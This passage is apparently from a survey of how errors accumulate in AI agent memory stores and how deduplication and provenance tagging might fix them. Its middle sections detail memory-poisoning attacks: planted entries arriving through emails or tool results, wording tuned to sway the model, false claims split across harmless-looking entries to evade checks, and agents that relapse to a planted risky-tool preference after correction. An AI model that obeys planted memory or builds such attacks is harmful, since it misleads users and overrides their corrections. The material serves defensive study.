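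Reports from deployed agents are suggestive at best. In *mem0-vigil-recall*, the developer jamebobob (2026) describes running a personal agent on a modified version of Mem0 for 32 days and then auditing all 10,134 entries, 97.8% of which were classed as junk. The agent stored entries using a small Gemma model for the first 20 days and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last 12. According to jamebobob, most of the junk came from the step that extracts facts from conversations. The 97.8% figure is not an error rate, because a junk entry can still be true.

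A small business describes a similar worry about its own team of agents in *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) and calls the problem session-state self-poisoning. The agents load files they wrote themselves, and the business measured how much of this text each one loads. To argue that the text does harm, the business cites how language models work, two examples and a matching result from other research, but it did not run a controlled experiment.

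Nous Research, which publishes the Hermes agent, warns users not to let two agents share one memory folder. Each agent loads the folder at the start of a session and writes to it automatically, so the two would build on each other's entries until the folder held things nobody intended. Nous Research presents this as a risk and doesn't report how often it happens. None of these accounts traces a single false entry through its copies.

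Even many well-documented repeats of an error would not prove that an agent had built on its own mistake. Dana's assistant could have written just as many entries for Room 204 by rereading the invitation every day and misreading it each time, without ever looking at its store. To tell the two causes apart, researchers have to stop agents from reading their earlier entries and see whether the errors still accumulate. One test of shared memory did this, and the number of false writes barely changed.

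## What has research on memory poisoning found about planted entries?

An outsider can also put a wrong entry into an agent's store on purpose, which security researchers call memory poisoning. The attacker controls details that are left to chance in an honest error, such as the wording and number of Dana's entries for Room 204. An attacker can word an entry to resemble the questions a user is likely to ask, send the same claim in several messages, and tie it to a topic that will come up only weeks later.

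In a search, whether a mistaken entry or its correction ranks higher is normally close to chance. But if an attacker has worded the mistaken entry to match likely questions, the correction is more likely to rank below it.

### From write access to ordinary messages

The earliest studies targeted fixed collections of documents, as Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues note in *MemoryDojo* (2026). PoisonedRAG is a well-known example. AgentPoison (2024) extended poisoning to agents and showed that a planted memory could take over an agent's actions, but it assumed the attacker could write directly to the store.

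MINJA, from 2025, does not rely on that assumption. The attacker only sends queries, which lead the agent to carry out a harmful plan and save it as a record of a past task. According to Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *From Storage to Steering*, these bad precedents can then reinforce one another as they build up.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) calls both attacks impractical because an outsider rarely has access to someone's memory store or account. That objection is weaker for an agent that serves many people from one shared memory, because any user could be the attacker.

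More recent attacks need no access, because the agent picks up the planted content during its normal work, from a web page, an email or the output of a tool. Torres and colleagues describe one such attack, Zombie Agents, that worked only if the agent stored the same content hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. The attack in *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) needs only one tool result, such as an email. The planted entry does nothing until the user brings up a sensitive topic.

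### How outside content gets into the store

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent can save outside content. The agent may obey text that tells it to remember something, follow standing instructions to save anything useful, condense a long session into a summary, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires text that reads like a command.

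Dash and colleagues tested six kinds of planted content in 3,240 cases, using two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often the content reached the store and, when it did, how often it changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps.

| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and followed |
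|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a routine reply from the user | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated across several inputs | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| False fact with no command | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Extra step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

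The two agents use the same model, so the large gap between them comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and places its stored memory in the model's instructions at the start of every session, so a planted entry reaches the model without any search. OpenClaw retrieves its memory only when it calls a search tool.

The third row shows another way copies can help a wrong claim. When an agent condenses a long session, the model treats a repeated claim as important and keeps it. On Hermes, repeated claims reached the store more often than any other kind of content. The six kinds also differ in other ways, so the table does not show how much repetition alone contributed.

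The rates in real use may differ. For email, Slack and web tasks, Dash and colleagues put the planted content directly in the prompt and labelled it as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would fetch it with a tool.

### How often a planted entry changes later behaviour

Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems, each with four models. Every agent first processed five days of simulated emails, meetings and calendar events. Then, in one of 16 scenarios, it received planted content in an email or calendar invitation. The agents stored the content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour in about 60% of tests.

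ExpeL was the most resistant system, with rates between 28% and 63% depending on the model. It stores past attempts at tasks, and Torres and colleagues think the model treats these as examples instead of facts.

Each store held only a week of work, and each test used a request chosen to bring up the planted entry, so the 60% is not the chance that a poisoned agent will go wrong on any given day. Yang and colleagues give a better idea of the effect on ordinary work. They added planted content to a single tool result, then had the agent work through a series of normal tasks, each in a new session. Their benchmark, MemoryDojo, has 155 such series, with up to 60 tasks each.

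The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 series that stayed within one area, such as banking or travel. The last two columns show how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in a later task. For the final column, another model first revised the wording over several rounds, using feedback from trial runs on the same memory system.

| Memory system | Content stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, revised wording |
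|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Four of the five systems stored the planted content almost every time, so most of the differences arose after storage. Graphiti keeps the full text of a session, but its search returns short facts extracted from that text. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the planted content word for word, but the search returned facts that left it out. Mem0 extracts facts before it saves anything, which probably explains why it stored the content less often.

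Revising the wording increased the content's effect on later tasks more than it increased retrieval. In A-MEM, the share of later tasks that retrieved the content rose from 89.8% to 93.4%, while the share of those tasks that it affected rose from 23% to 47%. An attacker can therefore choose words that persuade the model that reads the entry as well as words that match the question, whereas an honest mistake would be worded that way only by luck.

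MemoryDojo also traces how one false entry turns into several, which research on honest errors has not done. Yang and colleagues recorded whether each retrieved item came from the original session or a later one. Among the later tasks that retrieved any planted content, 18–40% retrieved at least one item from a later session, depending on the memory system. With revised wording, the range was 37–63%.

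These later items came from what the agent had done and written, or from the memory system rewriting older entries. They weren't just copies of search results, because the program left retrieved entries out of the record it saved after each task. Dana's assistant multiplied its mistake in much the same way. But planted content often contains instructions, and following them gives the agent more to log, so honest errors may spread more slowly.

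The attack was weaker when memory already held many harmless conversations. For 31 of the series, which mixed tasks from different areas, Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 such conversations. The planted content then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. With Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs, because a small chance per task adds up over a long series.

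This differs from Murshed's finding that thousands of unrelated entries barely changed the search results, probably because Murshed's questions all asked about the stored facts. Most tasks in MemoryDojo's mixed series had little to do with the planted content, so many harmless entries could match those tasks better than the planted ones did.

### Why checking one entry at a time misses some attacks

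An obvious defence is to check each new entry before saving it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,227 cases, with ten models and three memory store designs. It divides planted content into three levels.

At level 1, a single entry is openly false or harmful. At level 2, the attacker spreads a false claim over several entries that each look reasonable. Suppose Dana's assistant receives separate messages that finance meetings are moving to the new wing, that the new wing has only one meeting room, and that this room is 204. None mentions the budget meeting or contradicts the entry for Room 310. A reader would need all three to conclude, wrongly, that the budget meeting is in Room 204. At level 3, a single entry stays inactive until a certain situation arises, such as preparing a monthly report.

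The table shows how often the models gave the answer that the attacker wanted, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Judging model before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Newer models were not safer. Without a defence, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 66.9% of all cases, compared with 54.7% for GPT-4o. None of the defences in the table lowered accuracy on clean tasks by more than one percentage point.

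Gao and colleagues conclude that checks made when an entry is written have a structural blind spot for levels 2 and 3. Their figures support this better for level 2 than for level 3. The consistency check cut the attacker's success by 89% at level 1, 56% at level 2 and 64% at level 3. But the judging model cut it by 75% at level 3, slightly more than the 73% at level 1. A level 3 entry has a delayed effect, but it can already look suspicious when it arrives, for example if it tells the agent to send future reports to an outside address. At level 2, no single entry contains anything for a check to detect.

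Level 2 attacks can fail at the search stage because the reader needs every part. If a search returns each of three parts 80% of the time, independently of the others, it returns all three only 51% of the time. If the three entries were instead copies of one false entry, at least one would appear 99% of the time. When Gao and colleagues tested defences that check entries before saving, 39% of level 2 attacks got all their parts into the store but not all into the search results. When all the parts appeared together, they caused the attacker's answer 84% of the time.

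To confirm that the parts work together, Gao and colleagues removed entries from the search results and measured how much the answer changed. For two entries, they calculate

interaction = D₁ + D₂ − D₁₂

where D₁ and D₂ are the changes from removing each entry alone and D₁₂ is the change from removing both. Suppose a complete change of answer counts as 1. If the false answer needs both entries, removing either one changes it completely, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each entry contributes half of the effect separately, the interaction is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The measured average at level 2 was 0.18, which is positive, as expected for parts that depend on each other.

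The same formula gives a different result for copies of a mistake. If two entries both list Room 204, removing one changes nothing because the other still supports the answer, so the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Someone who tested Dana's entries by removing them one at a time could therefore conclude that each was harmless.

Filters that look for suspicious wording have a different weakness. A false fact can be worded just like a true one, so the text alone gives a filter little evidence that it was planted. When Torres and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini check their planted messages for hidden instructions, it flagged 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false information or made polite requests. Dash and colleagues used the same method with a larger model, which caught 84% of content with telltale patterns and 43% of content without them. Retraining other filters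 on planted memories helped only modestly.

Torres and colleagues' own defence scores each new entry on several points, including its source and possible harm, and screens entries again when a search returns them. With both steps at their strictest, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on three models and 20% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. These attacks were not adapted to the defence, and ones designed to evade it would probably succeed more often.

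Some of these checks could also block honest corrections. Torres and colleagues' screen can drop an entry that contradicts trusted information already in the store. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an article from the security company Forcepoint, proposes raising an entry's risk score if it contradicts an older one and holding it until the user confirms it. If Dana's store already lists Room 204 three times, her correction will contradict all three entries. Asking Dana to confirm it would take her a moment, but dropping it silently would leave the wrong room in the store.

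Some evidence suggests that this cost can be small. Torres and colleagues included changes such as extended deadlines in the work week they used for testing, and asked the agents about the changed facts with the defence switched on. For A-MEM, the agent they examined most closely, answer scores usually fell by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, those changes were ordinary updates, and the tests did not include a correction to a mistake that the agent already treated as reliable.

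### When the agent relapses after a correction

A user who notices that an agent is following a planted entry will probably just tell the agent. Xu and colleagues tested whether this works by giving agents a safe tool and a risky tool for the same job and planting a stored preference for the risky one. When an agent chose the risky tool, they corrected the agent in the conversation and then gave it more tasks.

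The agents relapsed in every trial once a later task caused the planted entry to be retrieved. This happened with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two frameworks for building agents. Agents with harmless memories, or no memories, never chose the risky tool.

The whole test took place in one session, so the start of a new conversation cannot explain why the agents lost the correction. As with Dana's two rooms, the model had to choose between an old entry and a newer statement that contradicted it. The old entry had an advantage because it returned with each new task.

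The 100% rate probably overstates the problem for ordinary mistakes. The planted entry was a standing rule about what to do, which is harder to ignore than a wrong room number. The agents' instructions also told them to prioritize stored preferences, but that was not the main cause. When Xu and colleagues removed that instruction in a related test without corrections, the planted entry still worked at least 94% of the time.

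The planted entry stayed in the store throughout, so these results are not evidence against deleting or replacing it. They are a good reason to do so instead of relying on the conversation to correct it.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Security organisations now treat memory poisoning as a standard risk. In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included memory and context poisoning in its top ten risks for AI agents. The list had input from more than 100 contributors. It reflects expert judgment about what could go wrong and does not measure how often these problems occur.

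Researchers have also shown that commercial products can be vulnerable. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a weakness that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An ordinary step in a developer's work could leave lasting harmful instructions in the agent's memory. The demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not that criminals have used it.

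Faizan's article is weaker evidence because it doesn't test a real product. It describes an invented travel assistant that reads hidden text on a web page, stores a fake booking service as the official one, and recommends it a month later. A short program then simulates this scenario. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that such attacks have worked in separate demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

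The best evidence of actual abuse comes from Microsoft (2026), which found companies trying to plant entries in AI assistants' memory for marketing. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise a page with an AI assistant. Some of these buttons also carried a hidden request for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft identified 50 different requests from 31 companies in links from email traffic over 60 days. The companies were all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health and finance. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available software made for this purpose.

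Microsoft found that companies are trying to plant entries in other people's assistants, but its findings do not show how often they succeed. It does not report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the request. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

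A planted recommendation may also be harder to notice than a wrong room number. If an assistant favours one supplier, the user sees only a plausible suggestion and has no reason to write a correction.

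## Does removing duplicates help the correction?

When copies of a mistake crowd out its correction, removing the copies is an obvious fix. In the earlier example of 19 wrong entries and one correction, a search for the top five returned the correction only 25% of the time. If the agent merged the 19 wrong entries into one, only two entries would remain, and the search would return both.

Removing duplicates would still leave one wrong entry alongside the correction, and the wrong entry would rank first about half the time. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Mem0's deduplication removed redundancy but not error. To replace the remaining wrong entry, the agent has to recognise that the entry and the correction are two versions of one fact, which is harder than spotting copies.

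### Identical text, similar text and the same fact

The simplest method removes identical text. The program puts each entry into a standard form, such as lower case with single spaces, and computes a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same text. If the store already has that code, the program skips the entry. This method keeps corrections, because changing the value changes the text. But it misses any copy that differs by even one word, so it would remove none of Dana's three wrong entries.

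A program can catch near-identical text by comparing the words in two entries. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both entries, divided by the number that appear in either. The table compares four new entries with "The budget meeting is in Room 204."

| New entry | Jaccard similarity | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The budget meeting is in Room 204. | 1.00 | Skip it |
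| The budget meeting is in Room 310. | 0.75 | Replace the old value |
| The hiring meeting is in Room 204. | 0.75 | Keep both |
| Monday's money meeting takes place in Room 204. | 0.36 | Skip it |

If the program treats everything above 0.7 as a duplicate, it will flag the correction and the unrelated meeting but miss the reworded copy. A threshold of 0.8 would flag none of the three, but only because these entries are short. When two entries have n distinct words each and differ in one of them, their similarity is (n − 1)/(n + 1). That reaches 0.8 at nine words and 0.95 at 39, so a correction inside a longer note looks even more like a copy.

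Large stores usually estimate this similarity with MinHash, because comparing every pair of entries in full takes too long. MinHash uses a hash function to turn each word into a number and keeps the smallest number for each entry. Every distinct word across two entries is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the entries' smallest numbers match only if both entries contain that word. The chance of a match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity, and repeating the process with many hash functions gives a good estimate of it. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups entries whose numbers often match, so that the program compares only likely pairs. Many systems use short runs of characters instead of whole words, which changes the similarity scores but doesn't solve the problem.

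The other common method compares embeddings and treats two entries as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. This can catch rewordings, but in Yadav's test, contradictions scored as high as restatements. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which two long sentences about funding differ only in the word "not" and have a similarity of 0.98.

*Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes an agent memory whose threshold gives the best balance between missed merges and false ones. No threshold can avoid both errors if a contradiction scores at least as high as some restatement, because any threshold low enough to merge the restatement also merges the contradiction. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes this argument about stores of cached answers, and it applies equally to agent memory.

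Processing two texts together is a better way to tell whether they mean the same thing than comparing their separate embeddings. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tested this on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but do not always mean the same thing. The score is the chance that a pair with the same meaning is rated above a pair with different meanings, so guessing gives 0.5. Typical embedding models scored 0.55–0.65. A simple classifier scored 0.90–0.96 when applied to the internal numbers of a language model that processed both sentences at once. Some rerankers, which also process both texts together, did no better than embeddings, probably because they were trained to judge relevance.

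### What happens to a correction that looks like a duplicate

If a system mistakes Dana's correction for a copy and keeps the first version, it discards the correction and leaves Room 204 in the store. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that filters out a new entry if its similarity to a stored one is at least 0.92. The system also goes through the store and suppresses the less important of any two entries whose similarity is above 0.95.

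If the system keeps the last version, the correction replaces the mistake, as it should. But the same rule would let "The hiring meeting is in Room 204" erase the budget meeting's room. It would also let the assistant's own wrong reply on Friday erase Dana's correction from Thursday.

A safer design handles duplicates and replacements separately. In *SLICE-Mem* (2026), the system keeps the earlier of two copies and marks the later one redundant. It marks an older entry as outdated only if a later message explicitly corrects it or reports a change. Both entries stay in the store and are linked.

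In *MELD*, Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026) measured how much a separate check for contradictions helps. They wrote 104 pairs of claims, of which 78 should not be merged. Their system wrongly merged seven of those 78 pairs when it used similarity alone, and one when a second model also checked whether the claims contradicted each other.

The check has to cover more than the most similar pairs. The system flagged 23% of contradictions when it checked only pairs similar enough to merge, and 96% when it checked all but the least similar pairs. About a quarter of the flags from the broader check were false alarms. Lovén and colleagues chose the thresholds using nine pairs built from the same set of facts, so error rates on real notes could be higher.

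### Tests of deduplication in retrieval systems

The share of duplicate text depends on where the text comes from. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that identical passages made up 0.16% of a collection of academic search benchmarks, 24% of a collection built from successive versions of articles and papers, and 80% of chats where a program resends the whole conversation with each message. Schelpe's company makes a deduplication tool, but any program that counts identical texts should get the same results.

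In *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System*, Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang (2026) compared several methods on 2,067 Wikipedia passages, which they split into chunks in 18 ways. Recall is the share of the relevant text that the search returned.

| Method | Chunks removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 0% | 71.4% |
| Identical text | 0.6% | 71.5% |
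| MinHash, threshold 0.8 | 0.9% | 71.5% |
| Same set of named entities | 6.4% | 70.6% |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.8 | 8.4% | 71.2% |
| Reading both chunks together | 9.8% | 70.0% |

The last method, the paper's own, compares each new chunk with the five most similar ones and drops the chunk if most comparisons suggest a duplicate. It removed the most text but had the lowest recall.

The entity method extracts names, such as those of people, places and organisations, and treats two chunks as duplicates if they contain the same ones. In *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering*, Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026) found that the method cut the number of chunks by 27–36% in several settings while recall stayed close to the original. Removing the same number of chunks at random lowered recall much more.

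For corrections, this method is safe only when the value being corrected is a name. It would keep both sentences about Peter Sagan's teams, because they contain different team names. But "Dan likes pizza" and "Dan hates pizza" contain only the name Dan, so the method would remove one of them.

These tests measure whether a search still finds the relevant text, not whether it finds the current version of a changed fact, so a filter that deleted every correction could still score well. Wikipedia also contains unusually little repetition. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) found that 1.4% of the facts in a Wikipedia collection also appeared in another passage, compared with 25.1% in legal texts, 49.7% in patents and 63.2% in financial reports.

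To find those repeated facts, Cho and Lee had a language model split each passage into single facts. A search with a low similarity threshold of 0.5 then found possible matches, and a model checked each one. Dana's store would also need to split its notes into single facts first. The notes about the agenda and the coffee both say that the budget meeting is in Room 204, but they record separate events, so the assistant shouldn't delete either as a duplicate.

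There is good evidence that merging reworded copies relieves crowding. Lovén and colleagues split the facts needed for each question among three agents, with half of the facts repeated across agents in different words, and then combined the three memories. Simply pooling the entries put 59.5% of the needed facts in the top five results, and merging reworded copies raised that to 63.0%. Removing only identical text did about as well as removing nothing, and the benefit of merging disappeared when the search returned 20 entries. Khan and Lipizzi's travel assistant improved for the same reason when it stopped saving near-duplicates.

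A system can also remove copies from the search results instead of the store, as long as it fetches enough extra entries to fill the gaps. When an agent requests five entries, *SLICE-Mem* fetches up to 21 and then leaves out those already marked as redundant or outdated. If 19 wrong copies and one correction matched the query equally well, fetching 21 entries would be enough to include the correction.

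### Recognising two versions of one fact

Detecting when two entries state the same fact works better if the comparison ignores the value. The subject and relation, such as "budget meeting" and "takes place in", identify the fact, and a correction changes the value. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports that comparing embeddings of only the subject and relation most clearly separated matching facts from merely similar ones.

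Yadav's memory product applies this idea without embeddings where it can. It treats a new entry as a duplicate if the subject, relation and value all match a stored entry. If only the value differs, the new entry replaces the old one. This works only if both entries use the same name for the subject, and people often use different names for the same thing.

Murshed measured how much that matters. In this part of StaleBench, a detector decides whether each new sentence concerns a fact already in the store, and if so the new sentence overwrites the old one. The detectors work as follows:

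- **Similarity threshold:** the new sentence matches the most similar stored one if their cosine similarity is high enough.
- **Exact name:** the detector looks for a full name from a list of subjects.
- **Fuzzy name:** the detector takes each run of capitalised words and finds the listed name that shares the most three-character sequences with it.
- **Name and alias table:** the detector also has a list of every short form in the test.
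- **Language model:** GLM-4.6 reads the new sentence and the four most similar stored ones, and picks a match or none.

For example, all four three-character sequences in "Ebrard" are among the 12 in "Marcelo Ebrard", so the Jaccard similarity is 4/12, or 0.33. An unrelated name would usually score close to 0.

The first two columns of figures in the table give the share of questions for which the search put the current version first. For short forms, the third gives the share of facts that the detector left spread over several entries, and the fourth gives the number of entries in which it wrongly combined different facts.

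| Detector | Full names | Short forms | Facts left scattered | Entries combining facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% | 55.3% | 98 |
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% | 89.3% | 3 |
| Fuzzy name | 96.8% | 71.4% | 13.2% | 35 |
| Name and alias table | 97.2% | 77.6% | 6.6% | 25 |
| Language model | 84.6% | 45.9% | 52.4% | 10 |
| Perfect detector | 97.9% | 82.7% | 0% | 0 |

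The exact matcher looks almost perfect when updates use full names. When they use short forms, it can't match "Ebrard" to "Marcelo Ebrard", so it stores the update separately and leaves the old entry in place. The question uses the full name, so the old entry matches it better, and 80.8% of first results were outdated. The similarity threshold is less affected because the rest of the sentence still contributes to the score.

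Most of the language model's errors were duplicates it didn't merge. With short forms, its four candidates included the right stored sentence 86.1% of the time, yet it left more than half the facts scattered. Murshed tried only one model and one prompt, and didn't give the model the list of names that the name matchers had, so this is not a fair test of what language models can do.

*TASK Memory* (2026) reports a better result from first comparing facts by subject, then having a model judge which ones match. Its memory system does not rely on text alone, but it has the same matching problem. With Qwen3-8B, replacing old facts this way raised accuracy on revised facts from 33.3% to 79.3%, close to the 86.0% reached with perfect matches.

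### Why the question needs matching too

Even with the perfect detector, the current version ranked first on only 82.7% of questions with short forms. The store held the right entry, but the entry might have "Ebrard" where the question had "Marcelo Ebrard", and the similarity search sometimes returned an entry about someone else.

Murshed therefore applied the fuzzy name matcher to the question as well. The system finds the subject's name in the question, looks up that subject's entries and puts the newest first. The table shows the results with short forms.

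| Where the system matches names | Current version first | Wrong fact first | Both versions in the top five | Entries stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entries only | 71.4% | 16.7% | 3.2% | 467 |
| Questions only | 83.1% | 4.5% | 98.3% | 995 |
| Both | 83.1% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 467 |

Matching new entries removes old versions before any search, which keeps them out of the context. It does not help the search find a surviving entry that uses a short form. Matching the question does, and it improves the first result, but the old versions remain in the store and fill the next places in the results, where they can still mislead the reader.

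Reranking by date, which needs no detector, put the current version first 73.7% of the time with short forms, slightly more often than matching new entries alone did. But it left both versions in the top five on 88.2% of questions, so judging it by the 73.7% alone would overrate the repair.

The matcher also had two advantages that a real agent may lack. Every question gave the subject's full name, and the list of names contained only the subjects of the test questions. When Murshed expanded the list to 2,995 names, matching on both sides fell from slightly above the perfect detector to 19.7 points below it, and matching only new entries fell to 28.6 points below it.

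Real nicknames are harder still. "VR46" refers to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, but the two names share no three-character sequences, so only an alias table can connect them. With real short forms and a complete alias table on both sides, the current version came first 98.5% of the time, although 42% of the subjects had no real short form and kept their full names. This suggests a good alias table is worth maintaining for people and organisations that come up often.

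Dana's assistant would have to work out the subject from the conversation and write it into the correction before any of these detectors could help. "The budget meeting" has no capital letters for the fuzzy matcher to find, and "That was wrong, it's Room 310" doesn't name the meeting.

### What merging can destroy

The most serious problem with removing duplicates is a false merge, in which the agent treats two different facts as one and overwrites the first. Loose name matching makes this common. When Murshed counted any stored name appearing anywhere in a sentence as a match, names such as "John" and "Democratic" linked 42% of 6,083 unrelated sentences to a fact in the test. Requiring whole names to match cut the share to 2.5%.

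StaleBench probably understates this risk. Its 468 test facts concern 467 different subjects, so a detector can do well by matching the subject and ignoring the relation. A real assistant stores many facts about each person. In *TASK Memory*, a store with 323 memories about 154 subjects, matching by subject alone wrongly retired 47% of the memories. If Dana's assistant stored a new time for the budget meeting, for example, it could wrongly retire the memory of which room the meeting is in.

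Merging can also lose history, such as the room a meeting used before it moved, or the separate occurrences of a weekly meeting. *MemMA* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model never to merge entries that have different dates or describe different occurrences of the same activity. This protects history, but it would also keep a new copy of a mistake every time the agent repeated it on another day.

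*MEMOIR* checks for lost details after a merge. One model writes the merged entry, and another compares it with the originals under three different prompts, one of which tells it to search hard for any missing fact. The check is sensible protection against careless summaries, but it doesn't test whether a fact is true. A merged entry that dropped Room 204 would fail, even if Dana had said Room 204 was wrong.

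Finally, merging duplicates can discard independent evidence. If three colleagues each checked the room and wrote down the same number, their notes look like duplicates but are stronger evidence than one note. In the earlier calculation, three independent reports of Room 204 outweighed Dana's correction, but a single report did not. An agent that merged all three into one plain entry could not tell these cases apart.

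The agent can avoid this by merging the text but keeping a list of who reported it, so a later vote can count independent sources. *SLICE-Mem* is stricter with records of events, treating two as duplicates only if they describe the same event and share a source or an explicit date. Either method works only if the agent recorded each entry's source when it first saved the entry.

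## Does recording where each entry came from help?

Dana's three wrong entries all came from one misread invitation, but their text doesn't show that. A system can keep this information by saving each entry's provenance, a record of who or what it came from and when.

### What a provenance tag can hold

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe an unusually detailed record. Besides the fact itself, each entry holds its source, a weight for that source's authority, the writer's confidence, the period in which the fact applies, and a list of who may read or change it. It also links to any entries it was derived from, called its parents. These links form the entry's lineage. With a few of these fields, Dana's store might look like this:

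| No. | Entry | Day | Source | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The budget meeting is in Room 204. | Monday | Invitation, read by the assistant | None |
| 2 | Sent out the agenda for the budget meeting, Room 204. | Tuesday | The assistant's own action | 1 |
| 3 | Ordered coffee for the budget meeting in Room 204. | Wednesday | The assistant's own action | 1 |
| 4 | The budget meeting is in Room 310, not Room 204. | Thursday | Message from Dana | None |

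To count reports, a program traces each entry back through its parents to an entry that has none. The first three entries all lead to the invitation, so each room has one report. In the earlier calculation, counting the three entries as one report lowered the chance of Room 204 from 59% to 21%. The agent can still keep the notes about the agenda and the coffee as records of what it did.

The source column helps independently of the count. Many models already give more weight to official sources than to private ones, but they can only do so if the prompt shows the source.

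### Finding copies that nobody recorded

Database researchers studied this problem long before agents had memory stores. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) examines how to find the true value when websites copy from each other without attribution. Its main idea is that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones.

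Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 equally likely wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its values. The chance that two sources give the same wrong value is then

- 0.2² / 100 = 0.0004 if they are independent
- 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0004 = 0.16 if one copies from the other

Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 400. A shared correct value multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement by 0.2. If the chance of copying starts at 20%, one shared mistake raises it to 99%, while one shared correct value raises it to 23%.

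The program then gives copies less weight. With these figures, a known copier's vote counts as 0.2, because there is a 20% chance that the copier provided the value independently. An original and two copies together count as 1.4 votes instead of 3.

Finding the wrong values depends on knowing which sources are copiers, and vice versa, so Dong and colleagues start with a guess and alternate between the two steps until the answers stop changing.

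They tested the method on book listings from 877 online bookstores and compared the results for 100 books with the authors printed on the covers. A simple majority vote gave the right authors for 71% of these books. Discounting copies raised that to 83%, and their best version, which also considered each store's accuracy and how similar the listed names were, reached 89%. In simulated data, weighting sources by accuracy without looking for copies did worse than a simple vote, because copiers that agreed with each other looked accurate.

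This method suits sources that each provide many values, so it has little to compare when the dispute is over a single room number. But an agent writes its own entries, so it can record where each one came from as it writes them instead of inferring it later.

### Checking for shared sources before saving

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to lessons that agents draw from their own work. Its system groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, and looks for evidence against each lesson. It then saves the lesson, rejects it or sends it to a person. The table shows results for 120 lessons that people had labelled safe or unsafe to save.

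| Rule | Unsafe lessons among those saved | Safe lessons saved | Lessons sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 44% | 100% | 0% |
| Check source and scope | 37% | 99% | 4% |
| Group related observations | 3% | 45% | 69% |
| Send all related observations to a person | 3% | 88% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 10% | 97% | 38% |

Grouping related observations kept out nearly all the unsafe lessons, but mostly by leaving the decision to people. The simpler rule in the fourth row was about as safe and needed less review. Both were much safer than counting repetitions, although all the lessons came from the researchers' own project.

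A harder test used 133 lessons from public records of coding agents. Two human reviewers decided that none were safe to save automatically, although the system's check had approved 11 of them. They initially agreed on only 59% of the lessons, so even people find these decisions difficult.

### What happens when a false claim enters a shared store

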